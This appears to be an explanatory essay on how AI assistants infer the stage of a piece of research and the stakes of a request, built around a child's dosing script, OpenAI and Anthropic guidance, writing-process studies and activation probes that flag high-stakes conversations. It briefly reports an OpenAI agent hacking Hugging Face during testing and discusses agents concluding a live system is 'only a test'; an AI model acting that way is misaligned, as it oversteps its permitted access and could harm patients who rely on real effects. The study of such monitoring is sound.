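Suppose an agent is fixing the dosing script and finds that the script writes each dose to a database called "ward_test", where the patients have names like "Test Patient 4". Everything suggests that the database is a practice copy, but under OpenAI's rule the agent should still act as though a nurse might read the next dose written there. The hospital can lift the restriction with an explicit instruction such as "This database is a copy with no connection to the ward, so treat nothing you write to it as real."

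The rule is lopsided on purpose, or at least it makes sense only if it is lopsided. Let q be the probability that the database is real, c the cost of being careful, and H the harm if the agent is careless with a real one. Being careful costs c whatever the truth is. Being careless costs qH on average, so care is worthwhile whenever

q > c/H.

Suppose care means a loss of 1 unit and the harm would be a loss of 1,000 (invented numbers again). The agent should be careful unless the chance that the database is real is below 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation still faces an average loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units from carelessness, compared with 1 from care. Being fairly sure isn't enough, and test names in a database rarely justify more confidence than that, since hospitals sometimes leave test labels on live systems.

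A second reason for the rule is that training has usually rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, which makes "this is only a test" a convenient conclusion for it to reach. An explicit instruction comes from someone who may know whether it is a test. A developer with a real sandbox only has to add one sentence to the system prompt. CNA notes that the new edition followed growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing.

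In the same revision, OpenAI moved its broader section on controlling and communicating side effects from root level down to user level, but according to Mowshowitz, the rule on treating side effects as real is root-level. The two levels are compatible if the section covers whether a side effect is acceptable and the rule covers whether to assume it is real. A user can accept a side effect by saying so ("yes, delete the old versions"), but neither the user's tone nor a folder's name can establish that the deletion won't matter.

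Mowshowitz also finds it strange that the rule mentions only side effects. If a user asks an agent to update a dose table, the new dose is the direct effect, so a very literal reader might think the rule doesn't apply. He suggests that the rule say all effects, including side effects.

The rule concerns an agent's actions, so it doesn't strictly govern a chat reply. An assistant that only comments on the dosing script doesn't directly change anything on a ward. But the reasoning still partly applies, because a placeholder in the methods section is poor evidence that no one is using the script. The assistant would need better evidence before dropping its warning about units.

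### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic tells Claude to attend to a person's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Suppose a researcher asks "Can you look this over?" about a trial whose dosing script has a unit error that can double a child's dose. Claude would be reading her too literally if it only proofread the text, and too liberally if it redesigned the trial. She presumably wants the script to give the right dose, which is too obvious to need saying. Claude's constitution also has a default in favour of volunteering relevant information, which would include the unit error even if she asked only about the methods section.

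The system prompt affects whom Claude should expect to be talking to. If there isn't one, Anthropic suggests that Claude is probably being used directly through the API and should act as a good general collaborator for that audience. Many of those people will be developers trying things out. If there is a system prompt but it doesn't cover the case, Claude should lean towards being helpful within the spirit of the prompt. The prompt's subject is still some evidence of who is asking.

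In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude might give more latitude to someone asking about maximum medication doses if it has good evidence that the person is a doctor. That example is about whether to share information that could be misused. The same evidence also matters when someone honestly asks Claude to review a script, because a doctor is more likely than a student to use the script on somebody. Claude should therefore speak more freely to the doctor and put the unit error higher in its review.

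Since Claude usually can't verify who has written to it, Anthropic recommends imagining the whole range of people who might plausibly send a given message in that context, and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Anthropic offers this mainly for requests that might be dangerous, but it also works for reviews. If 1,000 people paste in a dosing script like this one and ask for a review, perhaps 990 are students or researchers whose scripts will never reach a patient, and 10 will use theirs on patients this week (another invented split). Opening with the unit error takes each of the 990 a few seconds to read, but if the review leaves it out, one of the ten could lose a patient. A two-sentence warning would serve the ten just as well as a long lecture on clinical validation, which the 990 would also have to wade through.

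When Claude gives feedback, Anthropic wants it to be diplomatic but not dishonest. Claude can choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, but it shouldn't tell white lies or create a false impression through statements that are each technically true. In research review, Claude could easily mislead someone this way by praising the clear prose and not mentioning the problems.

Anthropic says that its honesty rules for Claude apply to sincere assertions, and that brainstorming or arguing a side at a user's request doesn't count as lying. Claude can therefore suggest ten ways to calculate a dose without believing that any of them is correct. If the user then asks which of the ten is safe, they are asking for a sincere assessment, and the earlier brainstorming doesn't excuse a wrong answer.

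Anthropic's advice on apparent simulations is similar to OpenAI's. The company tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply, and to consider what would be at stake if the situation were real.

### The dosing script under both documents

If the assistant has only the researcher's five words and the pasted text, OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance should lead to much the same reply. The assistant would report the unit error early, say that the error matters for patients, and review the methods section without flattery. It would also say that it doesn't know whether the script is in use. If it were an agent with access to the hospital's systems, it would avoid any change it couldn't undo.

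Commentators disagree about how similar the two documents are. CNA says OpenAI's rewrite echoes Anthropic's approach, because both companies now publish the values behind their models' behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened, since OpenAI still works with principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. Mowshowitz has the stronger case on the questions that matter here. A hospital that builds on an OpenAI model can look up whether context can override a default or only an explicit instruction can, and word its system prompt accordingly. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement, which may work better in cases nobody foresaw but makes the result harder to predict.

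The two companies' guidance applies differently if the researcher adds, "This is only a simulation exercise." Someone has to tell an OpenAI agent explicitly that the effects aren't real, and describing the task as a simulation isn't enough. Her sentence falls somewhere between such a description and an explicit statement. Claude would have to weigh it against everything else it can see, such as a database with real-looking patient numbers.

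Neither company's guidance seems to have a rule on research stage. Both companies write about intent, audience, honesty and harm, and readers have to work out how that applies to a draft or to a paper due tonight. OpenAI comes closest with its instruction to use contextual cues, but it doesn't specify which cues separate a first attempt from a final version, or how far to trust them.

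## Inferring the stage of work from text and behaviour

When nobody has stated the stage of a piece of work, an assistant has to infer it from cues in the wording of the request, the state of the document, the author's behaviour while working, and context such as deadlines, file names and recipients. Studies of writers support some rows in the table, and the others rest on ordinary experience of research.

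| Kind of cue | Example | Stage it favours | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "What if we dosed by age instead?" | Exploring | An author may think of this the night before submission |
| Wording | "Turn these bullet points into a paragraph" | Drafting | The paragraph may be a late reply to a referee |
| Wording | "Check the grammar" | Finalising | People also tidy a first draft before showing it to a supervisor |
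| Document | Loose notes and headings with no text under them | Exploring | Another part of the project may be finished |
| Document | "[cite]" or "TODO" | Drafting | Some authors leave these until the last hour |
| Document | Complete, consistently formatted text | Finalising | An AI system can write it in a minute |
| Behaviour | Many small edits for clarity and layout | Finalising | Some writers polish each paragraph as they go |
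| Behaviour | Long pauses and very little text | Exploring | The author may be at lunch |
| Surroundings | A deadline tonight | Finalising or release | The deadline may be for a co-author's comments |
| Surroundings | A file called "final" | Finalising | "final2" may follow |
| Surroundings | A letter to a journal's editor | Release | It may only ask whether the topic would interest the journal |

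### What people ask for at each stage

In *Co-Writing with AI*, Bodei, Brumby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 students at UK universities about how they use AI in academic writing. They divided the work into five stages, and the students ticked the kinds of help they typically asked for at each stage.

Among students who used AI to find ideas, 54% asked it to explain the topic generally and 38% used it to compare or refine ideas. For sources, 61% asked it to summarise articles and 46% asked for sources to back a particular claim. In planning, 54% wanted a starting outline and 46% wanted help ordering their points. In drafting, 49% supplied a rough paragraph and asked for better flow or a stronger argument, and 41% asked for help with awkward sentences. In reviewing, 75% asked it to check grammar and spelling, 43% to list unclear passages and 36% to give general feedback.

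Requests typical of the earliest and latest stages of work are easy to tell apart. Researchers probably haven't settled on an approach when they ask for a topic to be explained, but they probably have by the time they ask for the commas to be checked. Requests between these are harder to place, because "make this paragraph flow better" suits an early draft and a late one equally well. "Can you look this over?" is closest to a request for general feedback and is just as hard to place.

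No stage dominated. AI helped 55% of the students with ideas, 46% with planning, 44% with drafting, 43% with reviewing and 41% with sources. These are shares of students, not messages, so an assistant can't use them as the probability that the next message comes from a given stage. But they give it no reason to assume that most people arrive with early ideas or that most arrive with finished work. Knowing a particular user's habits may give an assistant a better starting point, since more than half of the students who used AI used it at only one or two of the five stages.

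Bodei and colleagues also describe students who turn to AI at the start and again near the end, with little in between. Of those who used it for reviewing, 61% also used it for ideas. An assistant with a memory of past conversations could have seen the researcher's first thoughts about dosing and nothing since. Her paper may have gone through five drafts, so the last stage the assistant saw is weak evidence of the current one.

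### The document and its surroundings

Tense helps an assistant tell whether a methods section describes a planned trial ("patients will receive 15 milligrams per kilogram") or one that has taken place ("patients received"). The cue can fail, because an author may write the methods in the past tense before the trial begins, knowing that the journal's editors will want it.

Polished prose used to be fair evidence that someone had spent time on a text. It is much weaker evidence now, because an AI system can produce a complete article before the author has decided what to argue. When Amar and colleagues compared their AI co-author, CoWriter, with an ordinary chat system, one participant complained that the ordinary system wrote the whole blog post as soon as it had the topic. The participant made it start again, but someone who saw only the first version might have thought it was nearly ready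 to publish.

Code can mislead in the opposite direction. A short script can go into use exactly as its author first wrote it, so the dosing script may already be in use even though it looks like a first attempt, with no tests, error messages or version number. The assistant should also not count the missing unit check as a sign of early work, because that would make the script's worst flaw a reason to take the flaw lightly.

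A named recipient is usually the most useful contextual clue. A researcher sending a dosing script to her supervisor is probably still drafting it, while one sending it to a ward manager is probably about to release it. A deadline shows when something is due but not what it is. A midnight deadline could be for a journal's special issue or an internal progress report. File names go out of date because people edit files more often than they rename them. A file called "dose_final.py" may still be under revision, and one called "test.py" may already be in use on the ward.

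### How editing changes over a project

*SCHOLAWRITE* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence about research writing. It recorded ten computer science graduate students as they wrote five papers in an online editor over four months. A browser extension captured 61,504 edits, and annotators labelled each with one of 15 intentions, such as generating ideas, producing text or improving clarity.

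Le and colleagues compared the first third of the projects with the last third, counting each unbroken spell of work on a single intention. Spells of editing for clarity rose from 43 to 99 and spells of visual formatting from 16 to 43, while spells of generating ideas fell from 23 to 11. This fits the usual picture of a paper moving from ideas to polish, though writers were still generating some ideas in the last third.

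Authors wrote new text about as often early on (221 spells) as late (227). Writing new text was also the most common activity, at 57% of all edits. An assistant that sees an author writing new sentences can therefore infer almost nothing about whether the paper is in its first weeks or its last.

Rearranging is the most misleading cue in these records because it became more common late in the work, though it seems to belong to planning. Spells of moving text around rose from 8 in the first third to 29 in the last. Spells of creating new sections also rose slightly, from 13 to 17, which Le and colleagues attribute to authors reorganising their material for submission. Some of the students in the UK survey did ask AI to order their points during planning, so a question such as "Should this section come first?" could come near the start or the end of a project.

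In most projects, the last third is still some way from release, so these figures can't separate finalising from late drafting. They also exclude anything the authors planned on paper or wrote in other programs. A single action is a poor guide even to the sitting it comes from, since 57% of sittings mixed three or more intentions.

A chat assistant doesn't see individual edits, but it may see a series of requests. Five requests in a row to shorten sentences or fix cross-references look like the late-stage pattern in these projects, though a single such request doesn't.

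### Inferring a writer's mental process

Yoshida and colleagues, who built the story-writing tool AToM CoWriter, tested how well a language model could infer from a writer's text and behaviour what the writer was doing. Sixteen engineers at a manufacturing company, most with little or no experience of writing fiction, each had 40 minutes to write a short story in Japanese. They kept their notes and the story in one editor, which also logged their behaviour.

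Whenever the engineers felt stuck, they chose one of six processes from Flower and Hayes's model and said aloud what was troubling them. If they didn't type for ten seconds, the editor played a sound to remind them to report. They made 152 reports during the sessions, and the table gives averages for the moments when they reported.

| Process reported | Minutes since the start | Length of story (characters) | Cursor in the story, not the notes | Last sentence complete |
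|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | 7.9 | 14 | 29% | 50% |
| Generating ideas | 17.2 | 156 | 24% | 69% |
| Organising ideas | 15.3 | 188 | 30% | 73% |
| Translating ideas into sentences | 23.5 | 305 | 25% | 53% |
| Evaluating | 28.9 | 679 | 89% | 90% |
| Revising | 36.3 | 805 | 80% | 100% |

Cursor position separates the two reviewing processes, evaluating and revising, from the others, but it doesn't help tell the first four processes apart because the cursor was mostly in the notes during all of them. Sentence completeness helps somewhat there, since writers who were translating had often stopped halfway through a sentence. The average story also gets longer with each row of the table, but elapsed time mostly increases too, and length partly reflects that time because any story grows over a 40-minute session.

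Yoshida and colleagues then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to name the process behind each report. They gave it the document, a summary of recent behaviour such as "writing speed is relatively high", and a description of how people tend to behave in each process. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 47% when it had the document alone. When they merged the six processes into planning, translating and reviewing, it was right 79% of the time with the behaviour summary and 74% without it.

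The writers reported some processes far more often than others, so the model's 54% accuracy should be compared with always guessing the most common process. Yoshida and colleagues told the model to expect about 40% of the reports to be about generating ideas. If that share is right, a program that always answered "generating" would be right 40% of the time, and the model's 54% is a moderate improvement. A random choice among the six processes would be right only 17% of the time.

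The improvement may be much smaller than that. The same prompt also gives the share as "approximately half", and the averages in the published results fit a count of 81 out of 152 reports, or 53%. (For example, the last sentence was complete in 69.14% of the reports about generating ideas, which matches 56 out of 81.) If that count is correct, always answering "generating" would be right 81 times, while the model was right about 82 times.

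The same reconstruction gives 112 planning reports out of 152, so always answering "planning" would score 74%. The model scored the same from the document alone, and got about 120 answers right when it also had the behaviour log. The log may therefore have helped the model a little, but its accuracy gives no evidence that the text did.

Accuracy is a blunt measure when one class is so common. Yoshida and colleagues also report F1, which combines two questions about each process. Precision, P, is the share of the model's answers naming that process that were right. Recall, R, is the share of the true cases that the model found. Then

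F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

which is low if either P or R is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores, so revising, with only about 11 reports, counts as much as generating ideas, with about 81.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's macro-F1 was 0.30. If its F1 for generating ideas was about 0.7 (an assumed figure), its F1 for the other five processes averaged only 0.22, so it must have missed most of those cases or confused them with one another. It still did better than a program that always answered "generating", which would score 0 on the other five and have a macro-F1 of about 0.12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did recognise some of the rarer processes, but apparently made mistakes on the common one as a result.

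On the three merged groups, adding the behaviour log raised accuracy by 5 percentage points but raised macro-F1 from 0.39 to 0.63. This suggests the log helped mainly with translating and reviewing, the two groups that a classifier would always miss if it guessed "planning" every time.

These scores probably overstate how well the model would do with new writers, because the descriptions of typical behaviour it received came from the same 152 reports that Yoshida and colleagues tested it on. A stricter test would take the descriptions from some writers and try them on others. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a current one might do better with the same evidence.

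The reports also come only from moments when somebody was stuck. In a later trial with ten people, the tool made a prediction every 30 seconds, whether or not the writer was stuck, and 49% of its predictions were translating and only 24% were generating ideas. The writers in that trial gave no reports to check the predictions against, but the difference is to be expected, since people who are writing fluently have no reason to report a block. An assistant that users consult mainly when they are in difficulty may likewise get a misleading sample of their work.

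The trial offers a hint that the inference was useful. The writers opened 20.5% of the tool's suggestions in the text when it chose them using both behaviour and the document, and 7.4% when it used only the document. The difference was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several measures (p = 0.094). Opening a suggestion also doesn't show that the tool had inferred the right process.

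The results relevant to a chat assistant are the weaker ones, which use the document alone. They also come from short stories and concern momentary processes, not the stage of the work.

### Other ways of labelling the work

Le and colleagues set language models a harder task with their research papers. The model saw the text before an edit and had to predict which of the 15 intentions the author would act on next. They scored the answers with weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each intention in proportion to how common it is.

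GPT-5 scored 0.41 without any training on the task. Always answering "producing text" would score about 0.42, if that intention was as common in the test data as in the whole set. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.04 before training and 0.64 after Le and colleagues trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer and much larger model, improved only from 0.12 to 0.13 with the same training.

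These scores need some allowance because the models saw only the text before the edit, whereas the human annotators could also see what the author did next. Le and colleagues also point out that the author's next step was not necessarily the only sensible one. Even the human annotators agreed with each other only at a weighted F1 of 0.71, on a sample of about 1,000 edits. The comparison between GPT-5 and BERT still matters to developers because it shows that a small model trained on a particular group of writers can beat a far more capable model without that training. However, five computer science papers are weak evidence of how the small model would perform with other writers.

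To find out which writing activities came up in each session, Amar and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversations afterwards and label each whole message with the most prominent of seven activities, from defining the goal to final review, or "other". Two doctoral students independently labelled 118 of the messages using the same instructions. This labelling is separate from CoWriter's own component for tracking progress, which works during the session.

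The model's labels agreed with the students' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so a program that gave every message the same label would score 0. Amar and colleagues also report a lower overall figure of 0.54, but that average includes two measures of how the writers and the AI engaged with each other, which are unrelated to writing activity.

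A kappa of 0.62 is the most encouraging result here for a chat assistant, because the only evidence was conversation. A live assistant might not do as well, since it has to judge a message before it knows what comes next. Even a correct activity label isn't enough to establish the stage of work, because in both of the systems that Amar and colleagues compared, about a third of the moves from one activity to another went back to an earlier one.

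Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, used a stage classifier in an English-writing application. It classifies the user's writing as brainstorming, drafting or revision, and the application adjusts its help to match. For instance, it explains useful vocabulary to someone who is brainstorming. The classifier starts with the user's second message, because the application uses the first to build a profile of the learner. A researcher who pastes her script with a five-word message would therefore get her first reply before the classifier had run.

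Of the four designs, this one is the closest to what a research assistant would need, since it labels the stage itself and acts on the label, but it has the least evidence behind it. Participants in Hou and colleagues' writing study rated three versions of the application, all with the same classifier, so their ratings can't show whether the classifier chose the right stage or whether choosing a stage helped.

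These classifiers cover only stages of writing and have no category for release. A model could correctly label every message as copyediting and still fail to detect that the script is going to a hospital ward this afternoon. Detecting that depends more on the surrounding context than on the text itself.

### Adding the cues together

Most messages contain more than one cue, and the cues can conflict. Suppose a researcher writes "It goes out tonight", but her methods section contains a "[cite]" where a reference should be. Her sentence suggests that she is about to release the work, but the placeholder suggests that she is still drafting it.

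Bayes' rule shows how much weight each should get. The assistant starts with a prior probability for each stage, which is how likely the stage is before it considers the cue. It multiplies each prior by the cue's likelihood, meaning the probability of seeing that cue if the work is at that stage. Then it rescales the results so they add up to 1. The figures below are invented, and the example leaves out finalising to keep the arithmetic short.

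| | Exploring | Drafting | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of "It goes out tonight" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Probability after that sentence | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| Likelihood of a "[cite]" placeholder | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Probability after both cues | 9% | 57% | 34% |

For the first cue, the products are 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 for exploring, 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 for drafting and 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 for release. They add up to 0.085, so the probability of release is 0.060/0.085, or about 71%. The cue is 12 times as likely at release as in drafting, which outweighs the prior odds of four to one in favour of drafting.

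The placeholder is five times as likely in drafting as at release, which reverses the result again, and drafting now leads by 57% to 34%. That is plausible, because "it goes out" doesn't say to whom, and people often send unfinished drafts to co-authors. But a one in three chance of release is still substantial, and what the assistant should do depends on the stakes as well as on these probabilities.

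The priors matter as much as the cues. For the hospital pharmacy's assistant, whose system prompt describes users who are checking tools before use, more reasonable priors might be 0.1 for exploring, 0.4 for drafting and 0.5 for release. The same two cues would then give release a probability of about 74%. Even a model that reads cues perfectly will be wrong too often in a hospital if its priors are those of a student essay service.

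The table also assumes that the cues are independent once the stage is known, so that seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. Real cues often share a cause. Suppose the researcher writes "It goes out tonight" and then "The deadline is midnight". If the assistant treats the second sentence as new evidence with the same likelihoods as the first, the probability of release jumps from 71% to 97% before the assistant considers the placeholder. But almost anyone whose work goes out tonight could have added the second sentence, whether the work was going to a journal or to a co-author, so the probability should stay near 71%.

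The assistant in that case would expect to be wrong about 3 times in 100 but would actually be wrong about 29 times. A third cue from the same deadline, such as today's date in the file name, would raise the assistant's confidence above 99% if it had the same likelihoods. The story-writing data have a similar problem because time elapsed, story length and scrolling all increase as a session goes on. A program that counted each of them separately would count the passage of time three times.

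The correct likelihood for a second cue takes the first one into account. If S is the stage and A and B are the two cues, then

P(S | A, B) is proportional to P(S) × P(A | S) × P(B | S, A).

The last term is the probability of the second cue given both the stage and the first cue. A placeholder has a likelihood of 0.10 for release in the table because it may be rare in released work generally, but authors racing a deadline leave more gaps. If 30% of papers going out tonight still contain one, the last likelihood for release should be 0.30. The leading stage then changes again, with release at 61% and drafting at 34%.

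No study described here has measured likelihoods like these, and a language model doesn't normally do this arithmetic when it reads a message. A developer can still group cues that share a cause and count each group as one piece of evidence. The deadline, the dated file name and the hurried tone belong in one group. A record showing that the ward ran the script this morning is separate evidence, and adds more than another mention of midnight would.

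## Estimating the stakes from a conversation

An assistant also has to estimate the stakes when nobody has stated them. Topic and tone are the easiest cues to notice, but neither is enough to determine the stakes.

### Why topic and tone are poor guides

The stakes of a request depend on how the answer will be used, which may not be clear from the topic. "Who discovered penicillin?" is a medical question, but a wrong answer would only lose somebody a point in a quiz. A request to convert a column from pounds to kilograms sounds like homework, but the stakes are much higher if a script uses the converted weights to calculate a child's dose.

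In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues studied 249,834 conversations from Claude's chat app. An AI model rated each one on how hard the outcome would be to reverse, how large an audience it would affect and how serious an error would be, then placed it in one of four tiers. Among conversations that involved a task, 12% reached the top tier, high stakes. For legal and financial guidance, the share was 24%. Topic therefore gives some indication of the stakes, but about three in four legal and financial conversations still fell below the top tier.

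Personal health and lifestyle guidance averaged a surprisingly low 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, below software development at 1.37. Many of the health conversations may have been minor, but the rating instructions probably contributed to the low score. Their examples of a serious error were a compliance failure, a security hole and a mistake in a public contract, none of which involved an injury. They also listed a bug in a small internal workflow as an example of "moderate disruption". A faulty dosing script on a single ward would fit that description, even though it could harm patients.

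The ratings are also approximate. Shao and colleagues tested each rating question by comparing the model's ratings with their own on ten conversations. The ratings matched 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until they matched every time on the same ten conversations.

Tone is also an unreliable guide to the stakes. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had GPT-4o write thousands of messages in which tone and stakes varied independently. One low-stakes message is a furious complaint that nobody will decide where to have dinner. In a pair of messages about the environment, both writers sound anxious, but one fears that a chemical plant is poisoning the local sea and the other is a teacher whose pupils have lost interest in composting.

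### Four questions about the dosing script

A better approach is to ask what would happen if the output were wrong. The table applies four questions, in order, to the dosing script in two uses and to the quiz question.

| Question | The script on a ward | The script in a study of old records | The quiz question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the output control? | How much of a drug a child receives | One column in a table of past doses | A point in a quiz |
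| Who relies on it? | A nurse, and a child who has no say | The authors, and later their readers | One team |
| Would anyone notice an error? | Possibly not | Probably, if someone compares the column with the charts | Yes, when the host reads out the answer |
| Could anyone undo it? | Not once the child has swallowed the dose | Yes, by rerunning the script and correcting the paper | There is nothing to undo |

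The first question is what the output controls, because if nothing outside the conversation depends on the output, the other three questions don't matter. Asking it also reveals changes in the stakes that don't affect the topic or tone. The script currently prints a number, so a person has to act on it before it can affect the patient. If a co-author adds a line that sends the number straight to an infusion pump, the stakes rise even though the arithmetic is the same.

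The second question separates people who chose to rely on the work from people who didn't. The researcher can decide how far to trust her own script, but the nurse may assume that somebody has tested it.

Whether anyone would notice the error depends on what the wrong answer looks like. If a nurse enters the 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, the resulting 660 milligrams is the right dose for someone who weighs 44 kilograms, so the number doesn't look odd. If the nurse entered 200 instead of 20, the result would be 3,000 milligrams, which a nurse would be more likely to question. An error that produces believable answers can also continue unnoticed, so over six months it may harm every child whose weight someone enters in pounds, not only the first.

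The last question is about the consequences of the error, which can be permanent even when the error itself is easy to fix. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions that allow a terminal agent to make local, reversible changes such as editing files, but require it to check with the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others. That is sensible for protecting a code repository. But changing 15 to 51 in the dosing script is also a local edit that one command can reverse, and if the ward runs the script before the edit is reversed, a child may receive the wrong dose.

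The pasted script is enough to answer the first question and part of the third, since nothing in it would catch a mistake. The assistant still doesn't know who will rely on the script or whether they already do. That uncertainty isn't reassuring, so the assistant should keep considering both columns for the script and not settle on the harmless one.

### A detector that reads the model's internal state

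Working through four questions for every message takes time and computing power. McKenzie and colleagues tried a method that takes much less of both, called an activation probe. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property of the text from those numbers. Theirs was trained to detect whether a conversation was high-stakes, meaning that a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences.

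They probed Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, and read the activations at layer 31, where each token has 8,192 numbers. Their main design learns two sets of weights. One set, v, gives each token a score for how strongly it suggests high stakes. The other decides how much each token should count. If aᵢ stands for the activations of token i and wᵢ for its share of the total weight, then

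score = σ(w₁(v · a₁) + w₂(v · a₂) + …),

where the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

Estimating the stakes from the main model's activations takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters would need about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This saving in computation depends on the main model already running and on access to its activations. A hospital that uses a commercial model through an API usually has no such access, so it would have to prompt a model to estimate the stakes.

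GPT-4o generated the training data. It first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same field and with the same kinds of people. It then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send, in four languages, four tones and four lengths, and rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as low and 8 to 10 as high. They discarded messages that scored 4 to 7 or that GPT-4o rated with low confidence, which left about 8,000.

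They also removed messages whose stakes were obvious from particular words, but a simple program that only counted words could still sort 88.9% of the training messages correctly. The word "crisis" indicated high stakes, for example, and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. The probe far outperformed a word-counting program on the evaluation data, so it must have learned more than vocabulary. Individual words still misled it sometimes. It flagged as high-stakes a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not after the word "emergency" was removed.

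For evaluation, the team had GPT-4o rate six existing datasets in the same way, dropped the ambiguous cases again, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. The last two columns of the table show how often people agreed on the labels.

| Dataset | Contents | Test cases | Two people agreed | A person agreed with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats with an assistant, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 80% | 89% |
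| ToolACE | Artificial conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 79% | 87% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 85% | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 78% | 84% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 85% | 92% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies | 1,513 | 58% | 75% |

None of these is a collection of research drafts or code reviews. Two of them consist largely of attempts to get something harmful out of a model, so the danger comes from what the user wants rather than from a mistake, as it does in the dosing example, where the user means well.

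### How well the detector worked

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen high-stakes case a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes case. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

Suppose three high-stakes cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three low-stakes cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a high-stakes case with a low-stakes one, and the high-stakes case scores higher in eight of them, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Even with this high AUROC, a monitor that must not flag any low-stakes cases would miss at least one of the three high-stakes cases, because its cut-off for flagging would have to be above 0.6.

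McKenzie and colleagues used development data to choose among probe designs. The probe's mean AUROC was above 0.95 on that data and 0.916 on the test data. Some drop was likely, because they chose the design that suited the development data best and because two of the six test datasets had no development portion. On one of those two, Mental Health, the probe did worse than nearly every alternative, and the team doesn't know why.

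The alternatives were language models of various sizes. Some were simply asked whether a conversation was high-stakes. Others had their output layer replaced by a classifier and were then trained on the same artificial messages as the probe. The probe performed about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best of the prompted models, Llama-3.3-70B itself, did better, with a mean AUROC of 0.929 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.970 in another. The probe improved markedly with as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used, and with more it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

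The results look much weaker when false alarms have to be rare. When the false positive rate (the share of low-stakes cases wrongly marked as high-stakes) was held to 1%, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model found 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

Both ways of preparing the data make these results look better than a hospital should expect. Discarding the cases that GPT-4o scored from 4 to 7 raises AUROC because it removes the hardest cases from the test. Suppose the detector ranks 92% of clear pairs correctly but only 70% of pairs with an ambiguous case, and half of all pairs in real use contain one (all figures except the 92% are invented). Its AUROC in use would be 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.81. The dosing script could easily be one of the discarded cases. Its subject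 suggests a 9, but a rater who noticed that nobody had said whether it was in use might well give it a 6.

Balancing the classes doesn't change AUROC, the detection rate or the false positive rate, because none of them depends on how many cases of each kind there are. But it makes a flag look far more reliable than it would be in ordinary traffic, where far fewer than half of cases are high-stakes.

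Later work suggests the probe's shortfall comes partly from its training data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, reused four of the six datasets with a different model, Gemma-3-27B. A probe trained on the same kind of data as the test reached an AUROC of 0.981, so the model's activations contain most of the information needed to reproduce the labels. With artificial training data that described the test conversations, the gains levelled off after only 110 to 170 examples.

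Checkervarty also trained probes on real examples from one dataset and tested them on the others, where they reached an AUROC of 0.87. A probe trained only on medical reports can therefore detect high stakes fairly well in a chat or a tool-using conversation, which suggests that the model represents stakes as something broader than a list of dangerous subjects. This is encouraging for research conversations, though the datasets are still balanced and GPT-4o produced the labels.

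Evidence of the stakes can also appear anywhere in a conversation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the same training data but treats high stakes as a property of the situation, so its stakes probe reads the system prompt and the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. In the dosing example, the only evidence that a ward relies on the script might be in the hospital's system prompt. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes have trouble with long texts and with conversations of many turns, and an hour's discussion of a pasted paper involves both.

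### Do people agree on what is high-stakes?

A detector can be no better than its labels, so members of the research team checked GPT-4o's labels by rating 20 examples from each dataset, with two people rating each example. When sorting examples into high and low stakes, raters agreed with each other 77.6% of the time and with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time.

It may seem odd that people agreed more with a model than with each other, but it is roughly what independent mistakes would produce. If each person departs from GPT-4o's label 13.3% of the time, and their departures are unrelated, two people will agree when both match the label or when both depart from it. That happens

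0.867² + 0.133² = 0.77

of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. GPT-4o's labels behave like a consensus around which individual people vary.

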